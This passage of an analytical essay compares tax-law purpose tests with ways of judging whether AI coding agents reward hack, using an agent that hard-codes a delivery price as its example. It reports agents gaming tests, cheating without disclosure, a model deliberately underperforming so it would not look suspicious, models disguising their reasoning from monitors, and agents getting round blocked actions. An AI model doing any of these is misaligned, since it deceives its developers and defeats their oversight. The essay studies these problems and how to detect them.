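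If the owner plans to use the function for tomorrow's orders, the condition is met. The function will charge a customer in Spain the Norwegian price. This fits Thaman's category of special-casing, in which an agent tailors its work to the visible checks but fails to produce the intended general solution.

The case is difficult if she asked for a function but at that moment cared only about the figure. The agent could resolve it by telling her that 14.90 is a stopgap and that the function still needs writing. Adding a pretend calculation around the number would make matters worse. In *Burlington*, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that treaty abuse need not involve artificial steps, but that steps with no real business purpose may be evidence of it. A pretend calculation would be similar evidence, since it helps neither a customer nor an owner in a hurry.

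An experimenter can vary permission separately from motive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) includes two conditions that both permit an act, but the act helps the agent in only one of them, so any difference in behaviour comes from the act's usefulness. An experiment on the delivery price would also do the reverse, keeping the score fixed and varying whether the owner says a stopgap is fine.

Some developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting" that Rogero (2026) describes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The model can then hack a flawed test without disobeying anyone. Rogero calls this more successful than some other remedies, though it has known gaps and nobody understands well why it works. In terms of the tax rules, the technique does not change the motive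 but removes the conflict with what the lawmaker wants. The developer's real aim is also unchanged, and the hacked code still does not work.

### When reward has shaped everything

Training on a score influences nearly everything a model does later. An agent may write tidy code and check its arithmetic partly because graders once rewarded it for doing so. If every such influence counted as a purpose, a low threshold would catch this good work along with the hard-coded price. The good work also couldn't show that the agent wasn't seeking reward because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

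The first tribunal in *Burlington* dealt with a similar problem by calling the buyer's Irish tax status part of the "setting" in which the buyer made its offer. An agent's training history can be treated as part of the setting too. It explains what sort of agent this is, but the reward becomes a purpose of a particular act only if the prospect of a score makes a difference on that occasion. The 5 per cent of hard-coding that occurs with neither incentive therefore belongs to the setting, even if old rewards created the habit, but the 35 percentage points that disappear when the scoring test is removed do not, because they depend on the prospect of a score.

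Developers train an agent precisely so that it will score well, whereas the buyer in *Burlington* had its residence for other reasons. The agent is therefore arguably more like BlackRock's British borrower, which existed only because of a tax plan. But the Court of Appeal separated the group's purpose in creating that company from the company's own purpose in borrowing. One can equally separate the developer's reason for training an agent from whatever the agent is responding to when it writes a function.

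The setting argument does not protect all good conduct, though. Suppose the agent checks its arithmetic in 90 per cent of scored runs and 60 per cent of unscored ones. The score influences whether the agent checks in a given run, so it is more than setting. The object-and-purpose condition still protects the agent, because the designers wanted it to check its arithmetic. Lady Justice Falk reasoned in much the same way about the treaty exemption in *Burlington*.

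Under this argument, some bad conduct also falls outside every purpose threshold. If an agent pads every answer out of habit, whether or not anyone is scoring it, reward is only the setting for the padding and not a purpose of it. The developer will still want to correct the padding, but doesn't need to establish a motive to do so.

### Which threshold for which response?

France reserves its automatic surcharge for the sole-purpose test, and pairing a lower threshold with a lighter sanction also works fairly well for AI acts. A mistaken finding does little harm unless it leads to something more serious than a second look at some code, such as a public accusation. The table lists a suggested threshold for each response to the delivery function, assuming the owner wanted it to work for every order.

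| Response | Threshold for the scoring purpose | Must the act defeat the reward's aim? | Applies to the delivery function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log or review the run | More than incidental | No | Yes |
| Withhold or divide the reward | One of the main purposes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the agent | Main purpose, over many runs | Yes | No, on the largest-share reading |
| Publicly classify the act as an exploit | Sole or essential purpose | Yes | No |

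Logging and review can use a very low threshold because a false alarm does little harm. An instruction to the agent can be just as strict. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a coding agent with a list of integrity principles, one of which is to assume that a doubtful act is gaming. Such a rule works if the agent can stop and ask, though the shop owner, with ten minutes left, might not welcome the interruption. Hu and colleagues found that review reduced the number of hacks that coding agents delivered, but that separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

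Withholding reward looks like the French treatment of a principal-purpose case, but giving or withholding reward in training changes what the agent does next, whereas repaying a tax saving does not change the taxpayer's character. Rogero stresses that training strengthens a successful hack. A developer who knows that an answer is bad should therefore not reward it, whatever the motive. The purpose threshold is more useful when the result is acceptable but the reason for it is suspect.

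Dividing the reward by motive shares a fault with dividing a tax advantage by size. Suppose passing the test is worth 1 point, and the agent keeps 0.55 because the owner's need accounts for 55 per cent of its motive. An honest attempt at the whole function might succeed before the deadline only half the time, averaging 0.5 points, so hard-coding would still score higher. It makes more sense to base the reward on what the agent delivered, with some credit for a correct price on time and the rest for a function that works on other orders. This resembles *Kwik-Fit*, in which the tribunal disallowed the increase in the interest and allowed the rest.

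Retraining aims to change a disposition, so rates over many runs are the right kind of evidence here. It can also alter behaviour unrelated to the problem, which is a reason for a higher threshold. But the result in the table is hard to defend. The agent hard-codes in 60 per cent of runs, and on a but-for comparison the scoring test accounts for 35 of those 60 points, yet the agent escapes retraining because the owner's need was slightly stronger. A developer would be right to care more about the 35 points than about which motive was stronger. The one-of-the-main-purposes test is therefore probably better for retraining, provided the pattern holds over many runs and several kinds of task.

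Publicly classifying an act should require the highest threshold only if the label describes the motive. Thaman publishes an exploit rate for each model from the logs alone, so no purpose test is needed. A developer who announced that an agent had hard-coded a price *in order to cheat* would need much better evidence. If the motives had 45 and 55 per cent shares, the developer would also be wrong to leave out the owner's deadline.

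Some responses should ignore motive. Hu and colleagues gave other agents code from an agent that had learned to hack its tests. After seeing ten of that agent's passing solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 85 per cent of its own submissions. Code that spreads in this way must be removed from the shared files, whatever the motive of the agent that wrote it.

### Does a motive test reward concealment?

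Agents may learn to misreport their motives if honest reports lead to a penalty, and there is good evidence for this worry. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65 to 86 per cent of episodes. Their reasoning recognised the conflict in 95 per cent of cases, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27 per cent. GPT-5.6, which cheated most of the three, had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas.

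Training can make the problem worse. Rogero notes that when developers base part of the reward on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, the model may keep hacking and disguise its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers without permission. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

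The objection is very strong against a test that accepts the agent's stated motive as true, but courts don't do that with taxpayers either. The 5, 20, 25 and 60 per cent figures don't rely on anything the agent wrote about itself. An agent could still make them unreliable by recognising the experiment. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a contrast between the grader's and the users' preferences as a test, and wrote the code that users would want. Højmark and colleagues also changed o3's beliefs through training documents, which is meant to make the experiment harder to recognise but takes far more resources than editing a prompt.

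Developers can also reward disclosure. Canada waives its penalty for taxpayers who report a transaction in advance, and developers could similarly let an agent keep part of its reward if it discloses that its solution is a stopgap. The agent would then have less reason to hide the stopgap. Developers would need to be careful, since the agent might learn to deliver disclosed stopgaps instead of full solutions.

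### Is an outcome test simpler?

A developer could ignore purpose and check only whether the function works, which usually takes less effort and is often good enough. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that his automatic rules had flagged as exploits and disagreed with three. He found no exploits among 50 unflagged runs.

But an outcome test depends on how it defines a good outcome, and that definition can fail to rule out hard-coding. The stricter check that Hu and colleagues use to confirm a hack has the same inputs as the original tests, so a program that has stored the right answers passes it. They report that in one experiment, most of what their Qwen models got past the strict check was hard-coded in this way. New inputs would expose the hard-coding, but someone has to think of them.

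Some evidence also suggests that good outcomes are not enough in training. In an experiment described in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass its tests even if it had to special-case an incorrect one. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction and trained the model on what was left. It then hacked more often. About a third of the reasoning in the training examples expressed an intention to pass the tests, but every final answer was honest, so an outcome test would have approved all the examples. The set-up was artificial, and two models that already hacked a great deal did so less after the same training. The researchers doubt that this is why leading models hack.

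Motive also helps a developer choose a remedy. Suppose two agents both hard-code the price in 60 per cent of runs, and removing the scoring test lowers the rate to 25 per cent for one but leaves the other at 60. Although both write the same code, a better test would greatly reduce hard-coding by the first agent and have no effect on the second, which needs clearer instructions about what to do when a customer is in a hurry.

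### Why not repair the reward?

The best of the three objections is that a developer can rewrite a test in an afternoon without having to notify the agent, whereas a legislature may take years to close a loophole, and taxpayers can object if the change applies to the past. Thaman reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent by hardening the environment, for instance by removing the agents' access to the grader's files, without lowering their task completion rate. Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and seven models then worked through 280 episodes without cheating.

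That result suggests that many of the earlier hacks came at least partly from confusion about which instruction mattered more. Applying a purpose test to those episodes would have been a slow way to find out that the instructions were unclear.

Repairs do not always work so well, as tax drafters would recognise. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was the same when the model was asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when it was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get round the block.

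In the delivery case, the developer can easily fix the test and should do so before arguing about motive. If the test checked fifty orders instead of one, the hard-coded price would fail. The agent might still hard-code it in about a quarter of urgent runs because the owner needs a figure. Whether that is a fault depends on what she wanted the function for.
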